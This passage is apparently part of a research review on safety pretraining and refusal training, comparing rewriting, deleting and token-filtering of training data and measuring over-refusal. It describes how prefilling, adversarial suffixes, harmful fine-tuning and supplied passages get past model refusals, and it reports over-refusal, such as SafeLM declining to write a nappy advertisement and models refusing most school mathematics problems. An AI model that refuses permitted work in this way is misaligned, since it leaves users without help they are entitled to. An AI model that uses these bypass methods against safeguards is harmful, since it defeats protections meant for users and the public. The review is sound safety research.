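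Trhlik and colleagues trained tiny models to fill in missing words rather than write text. The training data was about 100 million words of speech to children, children's books, subtitles, Wikipedia and similar sources. Despite the emphasis on children, 3.39% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. For a third model's training data, they had Llama-3.3-70B rewrite these sentences and discarded the 0.42% that it couldn't clean up.

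Performance was measured with tests of grammar and basic world knowledge, and bias by how often a model preferred a stereotypical sentence to its opposite.

| Change to the training text | Performance | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting toxic sentences | Slight gain | Small reduction |
| Deleting toxic sentences | Slight loss | Large reduction |
| Deleting as many harmless sentences | Similar slight loss | Less reduction than deleting toxic ones |

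Deleting toxic sentences did no more damage to general capability than deleting harmless ones, so the loss probably came from having less text. Rewriting avoided the loss by keeping the corpus nearly the same size. This advantage would matter most to a developer who is short of data, since one with more web pages than it can use could replace the deleted pages.

Rewriting was much less effective against bias. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that Llama may have introduced its own style and biases. The instructions could also be responsible, because Llama had to make each sentence neither toxic nor hateful "without changing its meaning", and a polite sentence can express the same stereotype as an insulting one.

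In a separate experiment, Trhlik and colleagues used a model to change the gender or race of people in about 85% of the text. Performance again rose slightly, which makes it less likely that extensive rewriting itself harms performance, at least for such small models. But they repeated training with different random seeds only for another method, which adds gender-swapped copies of sentences, so the slight gain from rewriting toxic sentences could be chance.

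This is the cleanest comparison of rewriting and deletion, because it used the same model and number of training steps, and deleting harmless text controlled for corpus size. However, it measures stereotypes, and the models couldn't answer harmful queries, so the result is more informative about capability than about refusals.

### Rewriting only the end of a passage

Rewriting a whole unsafe page removes the unsafe text from training, so the model can't practise responding to it. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a method called Self-Improving Pretraining, which leaves the beginning of a passage alone and revises only the next 128 tokens. The model learns to continue safely from an unsafe beginning.

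Tan and colleagues used a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B to do the rewriting. Without fine-tuning, the model tended to refuse to rewrite unsafe passages. They rewarded it for copying safe endings exactly and for making unsafe endings safe and well written. By the end of this training, its copies of safe endings shared about 98% of their tokens with the originals. Copying matters for general capability because it leaves the harmless part of the corpus intact, apart from occasional errors.

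The full method adds a judge, a language model that compares possible endings, including several written by the model being trained. The model being trained then learns to prefer the best ending to the worst. Tan and colleagues gave a Llama model with 1.4 billion parameters further pretraining on web text chosen for its unsafe content, and the table shows the results. The standard tests cover knowledge, reasoning and common sense. The win rate is how often a judge preferred the model's writing to the original model's, given an ordinary beginning.

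| Further training | Standard tests | Safety score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 | 76.9 | 50.0% |
| Original endings | 47.9 | 75.5 | 54.5% |
| Rewritten endings | 48.4 | 86.5 | 52.7% |
| The model's own endings, no judge | 29.5 | 99.5 | 2.0% |
| Judge compares original and 16 of the model's own | 49.1 | 91.1 | 73.6% |
| Judge compares original, rewrite and 16 of the model's own | 49.1 | 88.9 | 72.5% |

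Comparing the second and third rows isolates the effect of revision. Rewritten endings raised the safety score by 11 points and standard test scores by half a point compared with the original endings, while the win rate fell by 1.8 points. These results show no sign of a large loss in general ability.

The best overall results came from a version that used no rewritten text. Adding rewrites to the judge's options slightly lowered the safety score and the win rate. The main improvements therefore come mostly from the judge and the model's own attempts, and are weak evidence that revising the data helps.

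The model trained on its own endings without a judge had the highest safety score because it wrote meaningless strings of words and symbols.

Tan and colleagues also trained models from scratch. Rewritten endings raised the safety score from 85.2 to 96.7, but the models' writing beat the existing Llama model's only 1.6% of the time, compared with 1.3% for original endings. This comparison doesn't include the standard tests. It is also weak evidence of how revision would affect a fully trained model, because both models wrote so badly.

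### Passing SafeLM's safety to other models

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, report what looks like a large loss of general ability from safety pretraining. After both models received the same instruction and safety training, SafeLM averaged 27.42% on MMLU, CommonsenseQA, GSM8K and Winogrande, while SmolLM2-1.7B, which has the same architecture but ordinary pretraining, averaged 48.00%.

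But SmolLM2 was pretrained on 11 trillion tokens, according to Hugging Face's *SmolLM2 1.7B* page, about 18 times the 600 billion listed on locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct* page. The unfiltered model of Maini and colleagues is a better comparison because it presumably had the same training budget as SafeLM. It averaged 27.7% on the same four tests, almost the same as SafeLM. That model hadn't had instruction training, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the amount of training explains nearly all of the gap between SafeLM and SmolLM2.

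Shang and colleagues then tried to give other models SafeLM's safety without its weak general capability. The other model, called the student, writes a response to a prompt from SafeLM's safety datasets. At each token, training moves the student's probabilities p towards SafeLM's probabilities q by reducing

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens v. This part of the training has a weight of 0.7, and ordinary instruction and safety data has a weight of 0.3 to protect the student's skills. For the Llama students, whose tokens differ from SafeLM's, Shang and colleagues first matched up stretches of text and used a related measure.

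The table compares this method with ordinary safety training. Accuracy is the average of the four tests.

| Student | Attack success after benign fine-tuning: ordinary | With SafeLM | Accuracy: ordinary | With SafeLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 14.16% | 5.16% | 48.00% | 48.20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.74% | 11.57% | 51.29% | 51.10% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.66% | 11.86% | 52.08% | 54.51% |

The student models became more resistant to benign fine-tuning with almost no loss of accuracy, and the largest one's accuracy rose by 2.4 points. Without the ordinary data, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy fell from 51.10% to 47.35%, and its safety also held up less well.

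Training on the student's own writing also helped. When SmolLM2 learned from SafeLM's responses instead, its attack success rate after fine-tuning was 15.47%, slightly worse than with ordinary safety training, and its accuracy fell to 46.51%. This fits the earlier evidence that a model forgets less when it trains on its own text.

The safety benefit is limited. Attack success fell by 64% for SmolLM2, but by only 38% and 29% for the two Llama models. The smaller reductions could be due to the Llama models' size or to the mismatch between their tokens and SafeLM's. When at least 20% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, the SmolLM2 student was no safer than a model with ordinary safety training.

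After benign fine-tuning, SafeLM's attack success rate was 0.80% in these experiments, compared with 20.0% for the same recipe in *Safety Pretraining*. Differences in the fine-tuning or in how the model generated its answers may explain the gap, so the rates from the two studies aren't comparable.

If the transfer works as well for much larger students, a developer could include revised text in a small model's pretraining data and leave the large model's data unchanged. Any facts lost in the rewriting would then matter much less.

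### From small models to large ones

Tests on small models can miss a loss of capability that would appear in larger ones. SafeLM scored close to chance on MMLU, so its score couldn't have fallen much, whereas a large model that answers most of the questions correctly could lose many points. Small models also learn fewer rare facts, so a date or name missing from the training text may make no difference to a 1.7-billion-parameter model but weaken a larger one.

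Small models may also gain more from rewriting, because they can learn from the writing of a much larger model. An 8-billion-parameter model rewrote the text for SafeLM and for the 1.4-billion-parameter Llama, and a 70-billion-parameter model did so for the tiny models of Trhlik and colleagues. The developer of a leading model has no stronger model to use, and would probably choose a cheaper, weaker one to rewrite hundreds of billions of tokens. The benefit of synthetic text might then shrink or disappear, but the rewritten text would still lose detail.

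Some differences favour large models. Most pages in SafeLM's web data scored 0, so a developer could leave most of a large corpus unchanged. Many facts also appear on several pages, so a large model can learn a fact from one page if the rewrite of another leaves it out. This would protect well-known facts better than obscure ones.

Trhlik and colleagues offer some direct evidence on whether results from small models predict how larger ones will behave. They applied several methods for reducing bias to their small model and to BERT, an older model trained on about 3 billion tokens. The resulting changes in bias and performance were closely correlated between the two models (0.981). But the changes in performance differed more between the models than the changes in bias did, and BERT is itself tiny by current standards. They recommend using small models to find promising methods and then testing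 those methods on larger models.

Careful revision of a modest share of the text therefore probably would not ruin a large model, but we can't tell from the small-model results whether it would lower scores on difficult tests by one or two points. Sam and colleagues needed 32 H100 GPUs for six or seven days to pretrain each of their models, and a convincing test would be much more expensive. It would need at least three models with many billions of parameters, one trained on unmodified text, one on neutral rewrites and one on safety rewrites, all tested on rare facts as well as standard benchmarks.

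## Refusal of harmless requests

A model can become less useful without its benchmark scores falling, because most benchmarks give it little reason to refuse. Multiple-choice questions about school science, for example, rarely mention anything that sounds dangerous, and the model only has to pick an option. But when a user asks it to explain how to blow up a balloon, an overcautious model may refuse because of the words "blow up".

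Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the same harmful requests but with differently worded safe responses. The first version averaged slightly higher on six standard benchmarks, at 54.1% against 53.3%. But it complied with only 39% of the requests in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, while the second version complied with 71%.

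### Requests that only sound harmful

XSTest was the first test set designed to measure over-refusal. According to *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), it has 250 hand-written safe prompts of ten types, plus 200 contrasting unsafe ones. The unsafe prompts matter because a model that answered everything would score perfectly on the safe ones.

Later sets are larger, with 3,260 prompts in PHTest and 80,000 in OR-Bench, including a subset that even strong models often refuse. Sets of this size rely on automatic generation, so some of the prompts may not be harmless. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) uses a language model to check each request, but instructs it that nearly all the requests are harmless and that it should object only if "absolutely certain". This lenient check could let through requests that a model has good reason to refuse, and those refusals would count as errors.

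The older over-refusal test sets are becoming too easy for the best models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six recent models on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets and found the older sets close to saturated. These sets are still useful in most data revision experiments, because the small models used there have plenty of room to improve. For stronger models, *RefusalBench* (2026) has 141 prompts about biological research, with 15 separate prompts that a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of the time.

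### Four kinds of response

The four-way scheme that Maini and colleagues use is easiest to understand with an example. Asked how to blow up a balloon, a model could:

- give clear steps (helpful compliance)
- say only that the balloon needs air (unhelpful compliance)
- decline to give steps but suggest asking at a party shop (partial refusal)
- say that it can't help (full refusal).

Only the last two count as over-refusal, so the over-refusal rate would not change if a model went from giving clear steps to making vague remarks. All four shares are therefore worth reporting.

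A search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" can't make these distinctions. It also misses refusals without an apology, such as a response that only explains why an act is illegal. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) combines a phrase search with human review instead of using a judge model, because a judge model may itself refuse a request that sounds harmful. The review is needed because the phrase list includes "I don't", which is also common in helpful answers.

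Kim and Kim used a language model as the judge and counted partial refusals and overly cautious answers as failures to comply. The model's judgments agreed closely with those of human reviewers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### SafeLM on PHTest

Maini and colleagues tested SafeLM on 300 harmless PHTest requests, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They acknowledge a modest loss of helpfulness in their introduction but report no apparent loss in their results section. The caption of the figure comparing the models' responses describes the safety-pretrained model as more helpful than the others on these requests.

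The results section and the figure deserve more weight because they report the actual test. The introduction may date from an earlier draft, since it also gives the final attack success rate as 8.3% instead of 8.4%. Or it may refer to SafeLM with Safe Beam Search.

A sample of 300 requests is too small to rule out a modest increase in over-refusal. If two models both refused about 20% of such requests in general, chance alone could easily make their measured rates differ by six percentage points. The results do make a large increase unlikely, which is somewhat surprising because all of SafeLM's refusal dialogues end in a refusal. The ordinary text and instruction data in the rest of its training may have provided enough examples of helpful answers to prevent a large increase.

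Tan and colleagues, who rewrote the endings of unsafe passages, also used XSTest, but only to judge whether the model's output was safe. A needless refusal would have counted as safe and raised their safety score.

### Ordinary requests under two kinds of decoding

Sam and colleagues measured compliance on Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions, for models that began training on revised text at different points in pretraining. With standard sampling, the models that started immediately or after 20% of pretraining complied slightly more often than those that started later or not at all. The result is mildly reassuring, but most everyday instructions don't sound harmful, so the test could miss a model that refuses only borderline requests.

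With Safe Beam Search, an early start led to slightly more refusals, but a larger share of the answers that the models did give were helpful. Sam and colleagues suggest that early training ties the harmfulness tag more closely to truly unsafe content, so the search filters more precisely.

The higher share of helpful answers may not mean that users got more of them. Suppose a model refuses 10 of 100 requests, answers 72 helpfully and answers 18 unhelpfully. Helpful answers make up 80% of the 90 it gives. If it then also refuses four of the requests it used to answer unhelpfully, the share rises to 72/86, or about 84%, with no new helpful answers.

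Safe Beam Search can also stop partway through an answer when the model produces the tag itself. Sam and colleagues put these cases in a fifth category and propose showing the user a standard refusal instead. If the request was harmless, the user would then get another needless refusal.

### Why refusals spread

A harmful request usually contains many harmless words. If a model learns to refuse a request for help making a fake testimonial video, it may also learn to refuse requests that mention making a video, or even ones that begin "Can you help me". Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, call these harmless cues refusal triggers.

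To test the idea, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request and keep the rest. Before refusal training, a Llama 3 model with most of its refusals removed declined 3.6% of these cleaned requests. After training on refusals alone, it declined all of them. When refusals had a 20% weight in training and ordinary helpful answers made up the rest, it still declined 71.4%. Refusals became less common as the wording moved further from the original, but 45.4% of even the loosest paraphrases were refused.

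The cleaned requests can also help reduce refusals of harmless requests. Xue and colleagues paired them with helpful answers and trained on these pairs in place of ordinary examples. This method applies data revision to the query, so the harmful request stays in the training data with a refusal, and a harmless version appears with an answer. The table shows results for the same Llama 3 model.

| Harmless examples used alongside refusals | Refused: school mathematics | Refused: general requests | Refused: hard OR-Bench prompts | Attack success on SORRY-Bench |
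|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal training | 0% | 5.0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| About 22,000 ordinary examples | 95.8% | 57.2% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| 248 matched examples | 1.0% | 21.1% | 59.2% | 8.0% |

The matched examples prevented most of the needless refusals with about a ninetieth as much harmless data. They didn't bring refusals below the level of the untrained model, as Xue and colleagues claim. They also left the model somewhat easier to attack.

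Refusing 96% of school mathematics problems is an extreme result, and it depends on the training method. With reinforcement learning, the model trained alongside ordinary examples refused no mathematics problems. However, it still refused 98.5% of the borderline requests in the hard OR-Bench set, a problem that was not visible in the mathematics results. The OR-Bench refusal rate was 57.1% when the harmless examples matched the harmful ones.

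### How many safety examples to add

More safety examples usually make a model safer, but the benefit shrinks while over-refusal keeps growing. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 everyday instructions and added between 50 and 1,000 safety examples. The attack success rate was about 58% with no safety examples, 14.4% with 250 random ones, and 7.1% with 1,000. As the number of safety examples grew, the model refused noticeably more of the harmless requests in XSTest.

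Developers can use fewer examples if they choose them more carefully. Pham and colleagues' method, behaviour-aware sampling, selects refusals of harmful requests and spreads them evenly across categories of harm. With 150 examples, attacks succeeded 20.4% of the time, compared with 27.4% when the examples were chosen at random.

This selection also avoids some needless refusals in the source safety dataset. In one, the user asks for research on Kentucky's laws about store robberies, and the response begins "No" and warns that robbery is a serious crime. Training on such answers directly teaches a model to over-refuse. But over-refusal also rose with the carefully selected examples, so bad data can't be the only cause.

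An ordinary helpfulness score may not detect needless refusals. Pham and colleagues separately tested adding 50 examples of four kinds: refusing a harmful request, responding safely to a harmful request, refusing a safe request and answering a safe request. The helpfulness score on everyday instructions stayed stable in every case, even when the added examples refused safe requests. Fifty examples among 20,000 may have been too few to do much damage, but everyday instructions would also rarely trigger needless refusals.

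### The wording of the refusal

Kim and Kim changed the form of safety examples while keeping their number the same. They used the same 256 harmful requests and 1,024 everyday examples, and had a language model revise only the safe responses. Most of the original responses began with a stock refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and then gave reasons. The table gives the share of requests that the trained models complied with. MaliciousInstruct is a set of harmful requests.

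| Form of the safe response | Llama: harmless (XSTest) | Llama: harmful (MaliciousInstruct) | Mistral: harmless (XSTest) | Mistral: harmful (MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% | 2% | 49% | 0% |
| Reasons, then stock refusal | 60% | 4% | 60% | 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 2% | 56% | 1% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 6% | 75% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 80% | 5% | 83% | 8% |

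Removing the stock refusal made both models much more willing to answer harmless requests. It also made them slightly more willing to answer harmful ones, with a larger effect on Mistral. Across four tests with harder attacks, though, the models trained on reasons alone were about as safe as those trained on the usual format.

Part of the problem comes from repeating the same opening across training responses, even when that opening isn't a refusal. When Kim and Kim started every reasons-only response with "Thank you for asking!", a phrase unrelated to safety, Llama's compliance on XSTest fell from 71% to 44%. Replacing the stock refusal with 15 different versions raised compliance from 39% to 55%. A fixed opening seems to make the model base its first words on superficial features of the request. In another experiment, adding the stock refusal only to responses to requests containing "shoot"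 reduced compliance with harmless "shoot" requests from 88% to 72%.

These results suggest that a developer with a set of uniform refusals could benefit from having a model rewrite each one to explain the particular danger in its own words. SafeLM's refusal dialogues already include an explanation, which may have limited their effect on harmless requests. Rewriting short, identical refusals also reduced the safety tax on a reasoning model, as described earlier, although that result concerned reasoning rather than over-refusal.

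### Safe completions

A safe response can also answer part of the question. If someone asks which methods car thieves use most, a revised answer could describe the common methods in general terms and explain how to protect a car, without the working instructions that would make it unsafe. A bare refusal would be useless to a worried car owner.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to respond in this way. The model first learns to choose between a direct answer, a safe completion (general guidance without operational detail) and a refusal that offers alternatives. A reasoning model that is given the safety policy writes the example answers, and a judge removes the unsafe ones. The new model then trains on the requests and answers without the policy.

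Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a detailed but dangerous answer has h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a general answer has h = 0.6 and s = 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to prefer the general answer. An explanation with useful alternatives also counts as helpful, which gives the model something better than a bare refusal when it can't safely answer any part of the request.

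OpenAI compared safe-completion training with refusal training on two otherwise matched models. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, with the rest tied.

On a four-point helpfulness scale, an automatic judge scored the safe-completion model over one point higher on malicious requests but only slightly higher on benign and ambiguous ones. A bare refusal scores 1 and general safety advice scores 2, so a model could gain a full point by giving such advice without doing any of what the user asked. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risks, some of them harmless, helpfulness rose by about half a point and safety stayed the same.

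The experiment changed both the example answers and the reward, but mainly the reward. It therefore shows that partly helpful answers can work as a training goal, but not how much a developer would gain from revising the training text alone. Safe completions could also score badly on an over-refusal test, because a judge may reasonably count it as a partial refusal when a model gives only general guidance in response to a harmless request.

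*ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the model's refusals instead of replacing them, and steers the model towards adding explanations and constructive alternatives. This makes a justified refusal more useful, but a harmless request that the model wrongly refuses still goes unanswered.

### CTRL and D2D

The main tests of CTRL and D2D use harmful queries and everyday questions, so they don't show how a model handles borderline requests. A model that refused every request that seemed even slightly dangerous could match the safety rates Liu and colleagues report for D2D and still score well on everyday questions about cooking or travel.

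D2D may cause less over-refusal than ordinary safety data, because its revised texts answer harmless questions and add advice, so they contain few refusals for the model to copy. Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, tried a somewhat similar approach. They had a language model answer personality questionnaires and everyday dilemmas in the character of a kind and honest person, then fine-tuned other models on these answers and a small number of refusals. They report that this led to less over-refusal than fine-tuning on the same number of conventional refusals mixed into ordinary conversations. However, the refusals were also worded differently, which may explain part of the reduction.

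D2D's repeated safety phrases could have the opposite effect. A model might learn to associate certain topics with warnings and give those warnings instead of useful detail. It would often comply unhelpfully rather than refuse, so a test that counted only refusals would miss these cases. Researchers could run XSTest on models fine-tuned with and without D2D and report all four kinds of response, which would take little work compared with creating the revised text.

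## Whether text that keeps its information also keeps the danger

A fact-by-fact check scores a revised text higher for every fact it keeps, even a fact that was the reason for the revision. Suppose a web page explains how to harm someone by combining two common medicines. A faithful rewrite might warn readers never to take the two together because they can cause heart failure. The warning is accurate and useful to patients, but a poisoner could still learn from it which medicines to combine. A model that learned the warning could work back from heart failure to the medicines.

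Li and colleagues raise this objection against filtering as well as rewriting. They argue that a model can combine and reverse facts, so it can learn to give unsafe answers from text that contains nothing unsafe. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists whether this happens in practice as an open question. The question is hard to test on real text because nobody can list everything a large corpus implies.

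### An artificial world of drugs and outcomes

Li and colleagues avoided this problem with the artificial world described earlier, which they call MedSafetyWorld. It has 10,000 invented compounds, 1,500 health outcomes and 26,000 links that specify which compounds cause which outcomes, alone or in pairs. Templates turn every link into many short texts.

A forward text goes from a compound to its outcome, as in "drug B leads to heart failure". A reverse text goes from an outcome to a compound that causes it, so the same fact becomes "heart failure can be caused by drug B". Only reverse texts about unsafe outcomes count as harmful, because they tell a reader how to cause harm. Forward texts about unsafe outcomes count as harmless, because patients need to know about side effects.

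Li and colleagues pretrained a model with 135 million parameters on each version of the training text, then taught it to answer harmless questions and refuse harmful ones. All the models refused harmful questions when asked directly. Li and colleagues then tried two attacks, fine-tuning on harmless data and prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the answer so that the model skips the refusal. An attack counted as a success only if the model named a compound that causes the outcome it was asked about. On average, about 13 compounds can each cause a given outcome on their own, so a random guess would be right about once in 750 tries.

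| Version of the training text | Attack success, prefilled answer | Attack success, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts deleted | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful texts rewritten | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| All texts with unsafe outcomes deleted | Near zero | Near zero |
| Harmful texts deleted, safety verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Deleting the harmful texts left the same facts in the forward texts. The reverse texts about safe outcomes presumably taught the model to use a fact in the reverse direction, and it could then do the same with the dangerous facts.

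Deleting every text with an unsafe outcome stopped the attacks but lowered the model's accuracy on harmless questions by about 20 percentage points. Li and colleagues suggest that this left the model with too little data, but the missing side effects may be enough to explain the drop. One of the three kinds of question in the accuracy test asks about the unsafe effects of compounds, which this version of the training text never mentions. If the three kinds have equal weight, a model that scored zero on that kind and did as well as before on the other two would fall from 73.46% to about 49%, slightly below the actual 53.89%. The model therefore probably lost little beyond the deleted knowledge. That is still a serious loss for a medical assistant, which needs to know about side effects.

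### Did the rewrite keep the dangerous link?

The poor result for rewriting depends on what the rewritten texts contained. Li and colleagues give no example of their template's output, so it is unclear whether the rewritten texts still name the compound.

The results suggest that text that keeps its information also keeps the danger. If the template had removed the compound's name, the model would have learned nothing about causes from the rewritten texts, and attack success should have been close to the rate for deletion. Instead, attack success was 12 percentage points higher than with deletion when answers were prefilled, and 19 points higher after fine-tuning. With 500 test questions of each kind, the choice of questions is unlikely to explain gaps of this size, though differences between training runs might.

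If the template did keep the link, the experiment shows that adding a warning to a dangerous fact doesn't stop a model from learning it. The experiment doesn't test a rewrite that leaves the fact out. The rewrite used for SafeLM, for example, turned the most harmful web pages into dialogues that end in a refusal, which should remove most of the dangerous detail.

An omission that looks like damage on a fact-by-fact check can therefore make a text safer. A developer could allow for this by marking each claim in the original as harmless or dangerous and measuring what share of each kind the rewrite keeps. Suppose a page contains 20 claims, two of them dangerous. One rewrite drops the two dangerous claims, and another drops two harmless ones instead. Both keep 90% of the claims overall, but the first keeps 100% of the harmless claims and 0% of the dangerous ones, while the second keeps 89% and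 100%.

The fine-tuning figures are harder to interpret than the prefilling figures because two of the paper's appendices describe the fine-tuning data differently. In one, the examples ask which compound causes a safe outcome, and in the other, they ask what a pair of compounds causes. Training on the first kind would give the model practice at working backward from outcome to cause, as a harmful question requires, so it would be closer to an attack than to ordinary fine-tuning.

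### Safety verdicts between passages

Li and colleagues propose the safety verdicts in the last row of the table as their remedy. They call the method Safety Reflection Pretraining because it teaches a model to judge text as it writes. A small classifier produces each verdict, which covers a segment of up to about 100 words. An unsafe verdict names a category, such as violence, and comes with a marker that ends the text, so the model learns to stop writing there. The developer also adds verdicts to the answers in the later instruction data, and starts each answer with a verdict on the user's request.

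In the artificial world, this method kept accuracy on harmless questions at 75.00% while greatly reducing attack success. Including the verdicts in the pretraining text was essential. When Li and colleagues added them only during instruction training, prefilling attacks succeeded 44.2% of the time, compared with 7.6% when the pretraining text included them.

The method leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model and relies on the model to stop when it produces unsafe text. In one example, an attacker prefills the start of an answer about breaking into a car. The model adds a little more text, labels it as unsafe and stops. With shorter segments, the model produces less unsafe text before the next safety label. In tests on models with 360 million parameters, prefilling produced unsafe answers 21.2% of the time with segments of up to 100 words and 33.0% with segments of up to 1,000 words.

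### Verdicts at 1.7 billion parameters

Li and colleagues also pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text and compared them with SafeLM, which has the same architecture. Besides prefilling, they used an attack in which software searches for a string of seemingly random tokens that makes a refusal less likely, then adds it to the request. DirectHarm4 and AdvBench are sets of harmful requests.

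| Model | Unsafe answers: prefilling | Added string, DirectHarm4 | Added string, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verdicts | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| SafeLM | 60.9% | 24.9% | 23.6% |
| Verdicts in instruction training only | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Verdicts in pretraining and instruction training | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Unlike in the artificial world, most of the improvement came from adding verdicts during instruction training, which alone achieved more than 80% of the total reduction on each test. Adding them only in pretraining gave no protection against prefilling. The pretraining verdicts mattered more against harmful fine-tuning, which quickly erased the habit of giving verdicts if the model had learned it only in instruction training.

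SafeLM was about as easy to attack by prefilling as the model without verdicts. Li and colleagues treat this as further evidence that filtering and rewriting are not enough. But SafeLM also had different instruction training, and the table suggests that this stage has the most influence on these attacks. A fairer comparison would give SafeLM's pretrained model the same instruction training with verdicts.

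The next table shows general capability. The first column is the average accuracy on six tests of knowledge and common sense. The second is the share of 300 everyday requests that the model answered helpfully, and the third measures how well the model follows precise instructions, such as avoiding commas.

| Model | Standard tests | Helpful answers | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verdicts | 47.6% | 93.7% | 27.4% |
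| SafeLM | 51.7% | 88.7% | 13.1% |
| Verdicts at both stages | 46.8% | 96.0% | 28.1% |

The average on standard tests was 0.8 points lower with the verdicts, which could be chance, and the other two scores were slightly higher. SafeLM's higher average probably comes from training on six times as many tokens.

SafeLM's lower share of helpful answers is less reassuring than the over-refusal results its developers reported. It declined to write a travel itinerary for Japan in a Shakespearean style because it considered the style culturally inappropriate, and it refused to write an advertisement for nappies. Li and colleagues also blame over-refusal for SafeLM's low score on following precise instructions. That may be part of the reason, but SafeLM failed to give a helpful answer to only about one in nine everyday requests, so refusals would have to be much more common on the precise-instruction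 test to halve its score. Another possible reason is that its instruction data contained fewer examples of precise instructions.

### When outsiders control the model

The verdicts protect against fine-tuning only if the developer keeps control of the model. In the main test, Li and colleagues mixed about 30 of each model's original instruction examples into the attacker's dataset. They also started every answer from the model with verdicts with the token that opens a verdict. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could do both. With these measures, the model with verdicts gave unsafe answers 0% of the time after training on school mathematics and 7% of the time after harmful fine-tuning. The model without verdicts and SafeLM each gave unsafe answers more than 75% of the time after harmful fine-tuning.

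Someone who downloads a model's weights can leave out both measures. Without them, the rate for the model with verdicts rose to 20.75% after the mathematics training and 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. Li and colleagues tried adding to each verdict a short hint about what comes next. This strengthened the protection against added strings and prefilling, but the rate after mathematics training was still 33.5%.

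### Deleting a dangerous subject

If a model never learns a dangerous subject, the developer doesn't have to rely on it to refuse. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters and knowledge related to biological threats. The researchers used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The stricter of their two filters deleted every training document that contained at least two of these terms. This removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. For the last part of training, the milder filter passed such documents to a small classifier, which kept about half of them. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one.

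This filtering resembles the strictest deletion in MedSafetyWorld, because it removes harmless texts on the subject as well as harmful ones. But the filtered models showed no apparent loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology. They scored at chance level on questions about biological threats when they had no answer options to compare. They also resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject, more than ten times what models with earlier safeguards could withstand.

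Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They fine-tuned a small model to recognise text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, deleted the documents it flagged, and pretrained new models on the rest. Accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the margin over guessing. At the chosen threshold, scores on tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics, code and prose did not drop significantly. Stricter thresholds mainly reduced performance in chemistry and biology.

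The Anthropic study also shows that a good score for a filter doesn't guarantee a good result after training. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents was a large model with written instructions. When Chen and colleagues used it to double-check the small model's decisions, the resulting filter slightly increased dangerous knowledge. They suggest this happened because real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents.

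In *Deep Ignorance*, filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage with the answer, a weakness that fine-tuning tests don't reveal. A model with a search tool could therefore find the missing facts. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous text helped, but no combination of defenses withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages.

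*Deep Ignorance* also tried rewriting dangerous documents so that they taught false facts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote one version with subtle changes that a non-expert wouldn't notice and another with drastic changes. Adding the rewritten documents to the last part of training gave no convincing improvement over filtering. Fine-tuning filtered models on them often raised their scores on the test questions. The researchers suspect that the false texts still taught the models enough about biology to guess well.

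### Deleting words instead of documents

Deleting a whole document is wasteful if only one sentence is dangerous. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared filters that remove documents with filters that remove individual tokens. Their models were too small for tests of dangerous skills, so they removed medicine instead and tried to preserve biology. One sample document, an article about hydroponic farming, mentions foodborne illnesses in a single sentence. A document filter must keep or delete the whole article, but a token filter can replace just the medical words with a placeholder. The model then trains on the rest of the text and never predicts the replaced words.

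An unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as well as the largest token-filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters. It needed about 1/30 of the computation to match a document-filtered model of that size. Token filtering brought accuracy on two medical exams close to chance, slightly reduced accuracy in biology and had no visible effect on other subjects.

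Token filtering also made it easier to teach refusals. Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without a notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused both kinds almost equally often. A model therefore doesn't always need to know a subject to recognise questions about it. Rathi and Radford suggest that it can learn to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This wouldn't work for toxicity, because a toxic sentence can consist entirely of familiar words.

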